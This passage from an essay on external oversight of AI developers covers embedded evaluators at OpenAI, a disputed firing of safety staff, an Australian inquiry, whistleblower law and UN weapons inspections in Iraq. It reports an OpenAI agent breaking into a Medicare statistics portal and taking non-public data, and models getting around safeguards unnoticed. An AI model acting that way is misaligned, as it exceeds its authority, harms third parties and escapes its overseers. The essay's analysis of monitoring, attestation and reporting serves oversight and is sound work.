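If she is on the list, she can explain which monitor it was and who made the decision. Apollo can then look for a gap in the monitoring records, if the run falls within the models and periods it has agreed to examine. OpenAI may withhold records because sharing them is technically infeasible, or because of security risks or intellectual property, but not because they are unfavourable. If Apollo finds the gap itself, it can publish the finding. OpenAI may ask it to redact the evidence, and Apollo can tell readers how the redaction affects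 their ability to judge the conclusion.

If Apollo can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. Apollo can publish the remark if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, and readers will learn that something about monitoring remains unconfirmed, but probably not what the engineer said.

It is tempting to treat a refusal as an admission, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose half of all such remarks are true. OpenAI can't honestly confirm the false half, so it refuses every one of them. Suppose it also refuses 60 percent of the true ones. The share of refused remarks that are true is then

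(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375.

In this example the company suppresses most of the true remarks, but a refusal still makes a remark less likely to be true than it was before Apollo asked. Assessors could learn more if OpenAI had to confirm, deny or decline to answer. A false written denial would be risky, particularly in California, where SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have good reason to deny the false remarks and decline to answer about the true but embarrassing ones, so assessors would learn much more from a refusal.

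### Three dismissals

All of this assumes that the engineer speaks at all. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

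Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that characterisation. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. The public evidence does not settle what happened. The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right, because most of them don't know the details either, only that people who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs. The rules on staff contact do have one advantage for these employees, since an engineer on the approved list knows she has permission to talk.

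According to thezvi, all three former employees criticised the November agreements and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three are in a dispute with their former employer, so their view of its motives calls for some caution, but they know better than almost anyone what an outsider at OpenAI would need to see.

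### What the evaluators had asked for

Evaluators published their own ideas about embedded work before OpenAI signed the agreements. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* dates its "Principles for Embedded Evaluations" to 3 November, although another page on Apollo's website gives 30 September. The principles centre on assessments that test specific claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's pilot fits these principles well, with four claims and two public reports. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

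The pilot does much worse on access. Apollo had called for persistent access equivalent to an employee's, including the data, logs and documents that would let it check a claim even if a developer tried to hide something. OpenAI instead gave it selected material for four months. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

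An assessor who tests specific claims may never examine what the claims leave out. Apollo Research's earlier proposal for assessing training runs included "the process by which the developer responded to warning signs". The four claims at OpenAI are about models and monitors, and Apollo could confirm all of them without asking how managers reacted to an alert. thezvi points out that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic said its own evaluators would make this kind of check.

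METR's October proposal set out a way to investigate the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the proposal's request for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code and simulation tools. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the proposal, which was for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

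Confining METR to one training run makes the task manageable, and the largest run is a sensible place to start. However, Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Finding no problems in this run would therefore be little evidence that other runs, or the agents OpenAI's staff already use, are safe.

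OpenAI has improved its terms for publishing assessors' findings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post. Under the November agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still dispute what counts as confidential, but it has less power to soften the tone of what Apollo publishes.

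More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about the independence of embedded evaluators on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. They asked that frontier companies not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that embed evaluators, and that no payment depend on the findings.

Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business because it and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture's size may reduce its dependence on Anthropic, since even a client that paid it $200 million a year would provide only about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the managers of the joint group, who work for the same company as the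 evaluators, might care a lot about keeping Anthropic as a client.

Smaller evaluators have different conflicts of interest. Apollo, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), sells an AI agent monitoring tool that developers might want to buy. It doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a developer evaluate that developer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

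The letter does not call for companies to stop paying their assessors directly, although Gujarat's experience with pollution auditors is a good reason to want that. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC the worry is that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will then wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to work more closely with the assessors over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

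Anthropic had also said that standards were missing, so this is more than an excuse. Evaluators do share some general rules. SecureBio, for example, bases its practices on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But a company that lets outsiders into its training systems has to solve new security and confidentiality problems, so it makes sense to begin with short pilots.

OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, and the lack of a standard does not explain why. "Employee-like access" is vague, but OpenAI already has rules about what its employees may see and whom they may talk to. It could have applied those rules to the assessors and listed the exceptions. Instead, each assessor started with no access and negotiated for particular models, documents and people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments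 under the White House accord. The accord calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can meet it without keeping Altman's promise.

Transluce's second stay, planned for early 2027, should provide some evidence about whether access is deepening.

### What officials would learn

The agreements are private contracts, but Leicht wants the US government to rely on such assessors. He proposes that a few people from an outside organisation stay at each developer permanently, read its Slack and logs, and ask to speak with executives. He thinks they should watch the whole company instead of one model at a time, because some of the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before there is a product to test.

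He has reasons beyond the evaluators' expertise and contacts for preferring them to officials. Federal agencies are competing for control of AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another wins. An outside organisation could work for whichever agency ends up in charge. He also predicts that a Slack channel would go quiet if government experts joined it, and he thinks it is less intrusive to keep the state one step removed from private companies.

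No one has tested the prediction about Slack. If Balesni is right about the mood at OpenAI, some employees are now afraid to talk to private evaluators too.

Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. Until then, he thinks the White House could tell companies what it wants, and they would comply to avoid trouble. An official worried about a developer could ask the assessors embedded there for an account, and assessors who saw an imminent danger would know whom to call. Leicht accepts that this gives a lot of discretion to whoever is in the White House, and that the government would need some expertise of its own to oversee the assessors.

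More fundamentally, officials would learn only what the private contract allows. Suppose the White House asked Apollo whether OpenAI had monitored a training run throughout. Apollo might have heard about the ten-day gap but have no records or attestation. The published rule covers what Apollo may publish, but Apollo's duty of confidentiality would probably limit a private briefing too. Officials could ask OpenAI directly, but only if they already suspected a gap.

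A government body that depends on voluntary access has much the same problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the model was released. Replacing Apollo's researchers with officials would therefore achieve little unless the officials had a legal right of access.

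A legislature could keep outside assessors but let them report anything they learn to a named agency, whether or not the company attests to it. The law could also override any contract that forbids this. The attestation rule could still apply to public reports, where its protection against rumours is most useful. Officials would receive the engineer's remark as a lead and could then demand the records.

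The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would have the government license the organisations that verify developers' safety. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft some of the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might become dependent on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could reduce that risk, but assessors would also need the right to pass on what they hear.

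The European Commission can already demand information from OpenAI that it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act. That could include the unredacted version of an assessor's report, if OpenAI holds a copy, but would not include a remark that exists only in an Apollo researcher's notes.

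## Public hearings and employees who speak out

Legislators can question OpenAI's executives in public without having a contract with the company. Australia's parliament held such a hearing in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website without the government noticing. Employees can also go to officials without waiting to be asked.

### The breach and the delay

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

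OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing past tests and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month. Parliament already had a suitable committee, which both houses had set up on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international envoy.

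### What the committee heard

The hearing took place in Sydney on 6 October. The table combines Kwon's main answers from three news accounts: Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

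| Subject | Kwon's answer |
|---|---|
| Why OpenAI waited | It wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thinks it should share even partial information |
| Why it did not contact ministers | Staff saw a technical problem and wanted to contact technical staff, which was "not good enough" |
| Whether Australia would have found the breach itself | He agreed that it might not have |
| Other breaches in Australia | OpenAI had found none beyond those already public, which involved at least five government websites |
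| What the company has changed | It monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet |
| How far back its review of agents goes | To November 2025 |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | OpenAI would support it |

OpenAI had already published an apology the week before Kwon's and said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. Its September email had described how the agent got in and what it read.

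The hearing added more about how the company had made its decisions, such as why it waited and why it wrote to a technical inbox. The most useful admission from Kwon, OpenAI's witness, was that the breach might have gone undiscovered. This gave the government a strong argument for the duty to report such incidents that it was already considering.

Orr told the committee that Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. He said his company would have notified the government of any breach within days. The Straits Times' account mentions no private session and no questions taken on notice (questions a witness promises to answer later in writing).

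### What documents added in November

Kwon's explanation for the delay is plausible but incomplete. A company needs some time to find out what its agent did, but the next question is what OpenAI learned between 12 August and 10 September that it needed to know before sending an email.

Kwon may not have been the best person to ask why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers. He said, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", which described other people's reasoning. The employees who chose the inbox could have given a first-hand account.

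On 23 November, at a senator's request, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. In Information Age's timeline of these documents, the only two entries before OpenAI's email are the breach itself and the internal record of 12 August. After the email, the timeline follows the government's response day by day and sometimes to the minute.

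The documents show that the government was slow too. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI reported it. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Any reporting law will need to specify who receives a report as well as when the company must send it. The documents are better evidence for this than Kwon's testimony.

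### Questions from Congress

American legislators have mostly questioned OpenAI by letter. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security incidents (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked for the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and their letter to OpenAI also called for oversight hearings and a full congressional investigation.

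OpenAI replied on 31 August and referred Casar to a conference presentation, a blog post and the report by METR and Redwood Research, which did not cover how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings. Casar (2026) said the reply revealed significant security errors but called it insufficient because it did not include the logs.

Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation in September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he sent Altman 16 questions and asked for records of how the company handles rogue AI activity, all due by 1 October. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after it detected such activity "reckless". According to CyberScoop, he also complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. The internal records he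 requested could fill some of that gap, since they might show what managers knew when they restarted the tests.

Two other requests were better suited to technical detail. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models. These agencies have staff who could interpret the logs. Representatives Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing on how the models got around safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Engineers can usually discuss security weaknesses more freely at a private briefing than at a televised hearing, but the public may get no record of what they say.

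### What hearings do well

Hearings put a company's claims on the public record, where anyone can compare them with what it said before. In 2024, Kwon wrote to five US senators who had asked about safety at OpenAI. According to NDTV, the company told them it would uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. In Sydney, Kwon said the share used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage".

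These statements don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's original 2023 promise covered 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, presumably a small part of what it has now, and alignment is only one kind of safety research. But a committee member with the 2024 letter at hand could have asked Kwon to explain the difference.

Public attention also puts pressure on companies. Kwon said that the week before he testified, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The hearing itself can't have caused this, but the scandal and the summons may have. Kwon and Orr also made public commitments about how quickly their companies would report breaches, which will make any future delay harder to excuse.

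Witnesses also have legal reasons to be truthful. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a congressional investigation is a crime, even if the witness is not under oath. In Australia, a witness who knowingly misleads a committee risks being in contempt of Parliament. These rules discourage lies but do much less to make answers complete. Kwon said OpenAI had not discovered further breaches in Australia, a statement that would be true even if its review had missed several.

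### Why hearings find few technical facts

Committee members have little time to question each company. The Australian committee has 12 members, so if they split an hour of testimony equally, each would get five minutes, including the answers. They also had other subjects to cover. Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI, and that week's hearings also dealt with copyright. These are reasonable subjects for politicians, but they leave less time to find out why a monitor failed.

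The company also has a lot of control over who answers. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel an executive who lives in California to testify, so it got the witness OpenAI chose. Kwon could prepare for the likely questions with lawyers and colleagues. As chief strategy officer, he could speak for the whole company and make commitments, but an engineer who worked on the test would know more about what happened.

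Even a well-prepared member would have struggled to check the answers during the hearing. When Orr said Anthropic had looked for breaches and found none, the committee needed to know how the search worked and what it could have missed, but it had no transcripts to consult at the time. A committee could get more out of a hearing by demanding documents first, having technical staff question engineers privately, and then asking executives in public about whatever remains unexplained.

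### Telling officials what to ask about

Before 10 September, nobody in the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach, so no official could have asked about it. Members of OpenAI's security team had known for weeks. If one of them had thought the company was taking too long to report it, she could have told the government herself.

Such a tip can be useful even if the employee doesn't have the whole story, because officials then know which records to demand.

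Public warnings are often less specific. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Hawley's letter cited recent warnings from insiders, so such statements can help persuade legislators to act. But an investigator can't tell from a general judgement about a company's priorities which test, log or meeting to examine. The July letter from employees of frontier companies had the same limitation.

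### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but the OpenAI employee in this example would not clearly qualify. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

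A member of the security team might have the right kind of job, but the agent's reading of files on a statistics portal falls far below the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk. She would have to argue that the breach showed a much larger danger or that OpenAI had violated the Act. Services Australia is also not on the list of permitted recipients. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected crimes, but she would probably want a lawyer's advice before relying on them.

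SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give employees who use it monthly updates. The channel could help if managers don't know about a problem, but it is less useful if they know and have decided to wait.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and analyse its gaps. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish them for a protected report. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double her lost pay.

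Gitau and colleagues identify several weaknesses:

- An employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could point to almost any response as a defence.
- The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 would not by itself qualify.
- It does not protect employees from threats to their immigration status, although losing a job can also mean losing a visa.
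- It does not protect someone who goes to the public after other channels have failed.
- Researchers at outside evaluators may fall outside it because they work neither for the developer nor as its contractors.

The last gap matters for embedded assessors. Suppose an Apollo Research employee working at OpenAI learns that the company selectively reported its test results. She may know as much about the problem as OpenAI's staff, but on a plain reading the bill would not protect her if she reported OpenAI. Courts and officials have read whistleblower laws this narrowly before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to protect employees of subsidiaries.

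Legal protection after a dismissal can also come too late to encourage employees to speak out. Kwon's 2024 letter assured senators that OpenAI's employees had ways to raise concerns. But the three researchers the company dismissed in October feared that their former colleagues would stay silent, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

### Europe's anonymous inbox

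The European AI Office tries to protect employees who report violations by letting them stay anonymous. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language and then use a secure inbox to follow the report and answer questions without revealing their identity. The Office's two other channels, for general complaints and for companies that build on someone else's model, are not anonymous.

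Officials can use the inbox to ask follow-up questions, which they usually can't do with an anonymous letter. Suppose an employee writes that her company left two escapes out of its incident reports. Officials can ask her when the escapes happened and which system recorded them. They can then formally demand those records from the company, so the Commission never has to cite the employee as evidence.

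A very precise request could expose an employee who has spoken out. If only three people know about a log and the Commission asks for it by name, the company can guess who talked. Officials could instead ask for all the logs from that quarter, or send the same question to several developers. This would take longer and produce more to read, but the extra work is especially worthwhile when the employee is in California, where European law can do little to protect her job.

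### Partial and mistaken accounts

An honest employee can still be wrong. She may know that her team switched off a monitor but not that another team had installed a better one. Managers who dismissed her objection may have reconsidered it at a meeting she missed. Some employees have a grievance against a manager or a financial interest in a competitor. Anonymity makes these motives harder to assess, although officials can still ask an anonymous employee how she knows something and who else could confirm it.

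Officials can tolerate many mistaken reports if they treat each report as a lead to check. If one report in five is correct and each takes two officials a week to check, finding a real problem takes ten person-weeks on average. A false report does much more damage if officials publish it or act on it before checking.

Officials shouldn't judge companies by how many reports their employees make. Employees who feel safe raising concerns may make 20 reports in a year, while those at another developer who fear dismissal make none. To find out what is happening at the second company, officials would have to approach its employees.

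## Weapons inspectors and the questioning of Iraqi scientists

United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had to question scientists who risked far more by talking than an AI company's employees do. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team searched the country and interviewed many of the people involved. This makes the case especially useful, because what the inspectors believed can be compared with what Iraq really had.

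### What the inspectors had to check

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), began inspections alongside the IAEA in November 2002. Both teams had to leave on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began.

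The inspectors had to find out whether Iraq's declarations were correct and complete, and they had the right to go anywhere at any time. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, many expected to finish within about a year because the plan assumed that Iraq would cooperate. A United Nations (1999) report lists their five sources of information: Iraq's declarations, site inspections, interviews, Iraqi documents and help from other governments.

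### What Iraq hid until 1995

Iraq's first declarations hid weapons programmes. In 1991 it admitted only to laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent, but in 1996 it declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes. It also at first declared a single site for biological weapons research and no production.

UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) describes how inspectors missed the production sites. Iraq had built a plant called Al Hakam to make biological weapons, but declared it as a civilian plant for products such as vaccines. Inspectors went there in 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1994. They noticed the air defences, the bunker-like buildings and the weak economic case. But their samples tested negative, and Al Hakam lacked the safety barriers they expected in a place that handled dangerous germs, so they concluded that nobody could be making them there. Iraq had accepted more risk than they thought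 anyone would. Because the inspectors made the same assumption each time, they learned little more from four years of visits than they would have from one visit.

At Al Dawrah, Iraq had made a biological agent in a genuine vaccine factory with hardly any changes to the equipment. Inspectors visited between 1991 and 1995, took no samples, and judged the factory legitimate.

The inspectors made progress when they got evidence that Iraq didn't control. Another government told UNSCOM about large imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq could not explain these imports, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 branches of foreign banks had done business with Iraq's weapons programmes, and Iraq could not remove the files these companies held.

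On 8 August 1995, Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of weapons production, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq then withdrew its latest biological declaration and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. On 20 August, Iraqi officials took the head of UNSCOM to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. They showed his team more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes, most full of documents, according to the IAEA. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding the papers, but inspectors noticed that they looked surprisingly clean for something stored on a chicken farm, The Independent reported.

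UNSCOM first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, two days after it got the documents. By then, his defection had already produced its most valuable results, presumably because Iraq wanted to disclose things before he did. A company might similarly tell officials more once it knows that a well-informed employee is willing to talk to them.

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records an interview of about three hours, translated by an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, and that he had himself ordered its chemical weapons destroyed. Iraq had in fact destroyed the weapons, though the inspectors had good reason to doubt a man who had run the programmes Iraq had just admitted hiding.

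### Twelve thousand pages and 731 inspections

Iraq's declarations after 1995 were much more detailed. Looking back in 2007, UNMOVIC thought much of the material in them was accurate. Inspectors had doubted it at the time, partly because Iraq said it had destroyed many of its records and filled the gaps from memory and guesswork.

In December 2002, Iraq submitted a new declaration of more than 12,000 pages. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) concluded that it contained little new information about banned weapons. The biological part was essentially a rearranged version of a 1997 declaration. The lack of new information looked evasive, but a government that had no weapons left and had destroyed its records would also have had little new to report.

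The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. UNMOVIC gave no notice of its visits and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about any of them in advance. By the end of February 2003, its samples had been consistent with Iraq's declarations. It had found some empty chemical warheads but no significant quantities of banned weapons, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile, which could fly further than the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq had itself declared the missile and the tests in which it exceeded that limit.

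The visits also had a deterrent effect. UNMOVIC found that Iraq worked on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, but not while the UN's missile monitoring system was fully in place.

### The observer in the room

Iraqi officials often sat in on interviews with scientists. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to interview anyone they chose without an observer, inside or outside Iraq. But scientists who were frightened could still refuse these interviews.

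By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a joint press statement from UNMOVIC and the IAEA (2003). One man arrived at the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted that the official stay as a witness. A few days earlier, an IAEA team had visited someone at his workplace, but he refused to talk in private, so they interviewed him with a government representative present, according to a separate IAEA statement (2003).

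Other scientists agreed to do without an observer but recorded the conversation and kept the tape. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said in a speech published by VOA that the agency had held four interviews like this by 14 February. A tape recorder can inhibit a scientist almost as much as an observer does, because the scientist doesn't know who will demand the tape. Reuters reported that UNMOVIC held its first private interviews without a recorder on 6 and 7 February, with three scientists.

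In total, inspectors requested 54 private interviews and got 14. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Security Council that interviews abroad might be the best way to ensure people could speak freely. He said the IAEA intended to request some shortly, but the inspectors had to leave Iraq 11 days later.

Even a scientist with nothing to reveal had good reason to want a witness who could assure the government that he had revealed nothing, so a refusal was not necessarily a sign of guilt. Since the weapons no longer existed, fear probably explains more of the refusals than secrets about hidden stocks do.

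Observers also made honest answers less useful. Imagine that Iraq did have hidden weapons, and that each scientist had a 10 percent chance of revealing them in a private interview. If the scientists decided independently, the chance that all 14 would stay silent is

0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23,

so 14 denials would be only modest evidence that the weapons were gone. If all 54 had agreed to talk, the chance would have been 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.3 percent. With an observer present, the chance that any of them would reveal the weapons might be close to zero, and then even hundreds of denials would tell inspectors nothing. The scientists who said the weapons were gone were telling the truth, but they couldn't say it in a way that gave inspectors much reason to believe them.

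The scientists' decisions were not really independent, because they all feared the same government, and even a private interview could not remove that fear. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, warned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that the regime had put the credibility of every interview in doubt. He also said that his team had managed to interview only a handful of the many people who, according to Iraq, had helped destroy the weapons in 1991.

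UNMOVIC admits that the inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope that an answer would produce a lead, and that this did not work well. Interpreters struggled with technical terms and local expressions, and some recordings were impossible to understand. When inspectors compared notes afterwards, they found that they had interpreted the same answers very differently. UNMOVIC recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail and plan who will ask which question, and when.

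### Checking interviews against records

The IAEA got useful information even from interviews with an observer present, because it could check the answers. Its clearest success concerned Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, but it had specified their dimensions more precisely than rockets seemed to require.

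The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how inspectors investigated whether Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges. They collected design documents, purchase records, samples and the minutes of committee meetings, and interviewed Iraqis about them. They learned that some time before 1987, engineers had based the original specifications on measurements of a few imported rockets. When their copies didn't work well, a series of committees changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

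A scientist's claim that the tubes were for rockets would have been weak evidence on its own, especially with an official listening. It became much more credible when it matched years of committee minutes. Officials could check the engineer's remark about the switched-off monitor the same way. Even if she made it with a manager in the room, they could see whether the alarm log shows many false alarms.

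Inspectors also need to check that documents are authentic. Several governments gave the IAEA papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the papers were not authentic.

### Missing weapons that did not exist

In January 2003, Blix (2003) told the Security Council that Iraq had not accounted for 6,500 chemical bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He also reported strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it had declared. By March, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) was 173 pages long.

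Weapons can be missing from the accounts without existing. Inspectors estimated what Iraq had left with a simple sum:

remaining = produced − used − destroyed.

Suppose a country made 100,000 chemical shells, fired 80,000 in a war and destroyed 20,000. If nobody kept good records of the fighting, the number fired could easily be wrong by 5 percent, or 4,000 shells. An error of that size might make the accounts show 4,000 missing shells when none exist, or hide 4,000 real ones.

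Iraq had made this problem worse in 1991 by destroying weapons and records without inspectors present. In February 2003 it dug up the remains of what it said were 118 biological bombs. UNMOVIC accepted that the remains supported Iraq's story but couldn't confirm the number of bombs.

Blix told the Council in June 2003 that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something existed just because it was unaccounted for. American intelligence agencies had been much less cautious in October 2002. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, published its main findings in 2004.

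| | US intelligence, October 2002 | Inspectors, early 2003 | What Iraq really had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No evidence of a revival | No active programme since 1991 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Iraq had them | No significant finds, but many items unaccounted for | No stockpiles, only some old munitions from before 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq had some that exceeded the limit | Al Samoud 2 exceeded it | Missiles that exceeded the limit |

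The inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies, partly because they could visit the places the agencies suspected and were more willing to leave a question open. But they also became more suspicious after 1995. UNMOVIC says that they increasingly expected Iraq to prove it had nothing left, and that this was "in many cases" a "mission impossible". Iraq's early lies had made its later, mostly accurate declarations hard to believe.

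Even the Iraq Survey Group couldn't establish whether Iraq had fully accounted for its VX, and reported that the accounting was still inadequate. But it settled some other questions by talking to people. In 2004, Iraqi scientists admitted to the group that they had destroyed biological agent at a place they had never declared. Iraq's declaration had been right about the main point but still contained a false detail.

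*Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's 2004 report, concludes that Saddam Hussein wanted to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but had no formal written plan. His lieutenants knew of this intention from years of working with him and from occasional remarks he made. Inspectors could not have discovered it by searching for documents. However, the lieutenants' accounts are weaker evidence than a written order would be, because they were recalling hints from a leader who had since been overthrown, and some were in detention when they gave their accounts.

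### South Africa's open books

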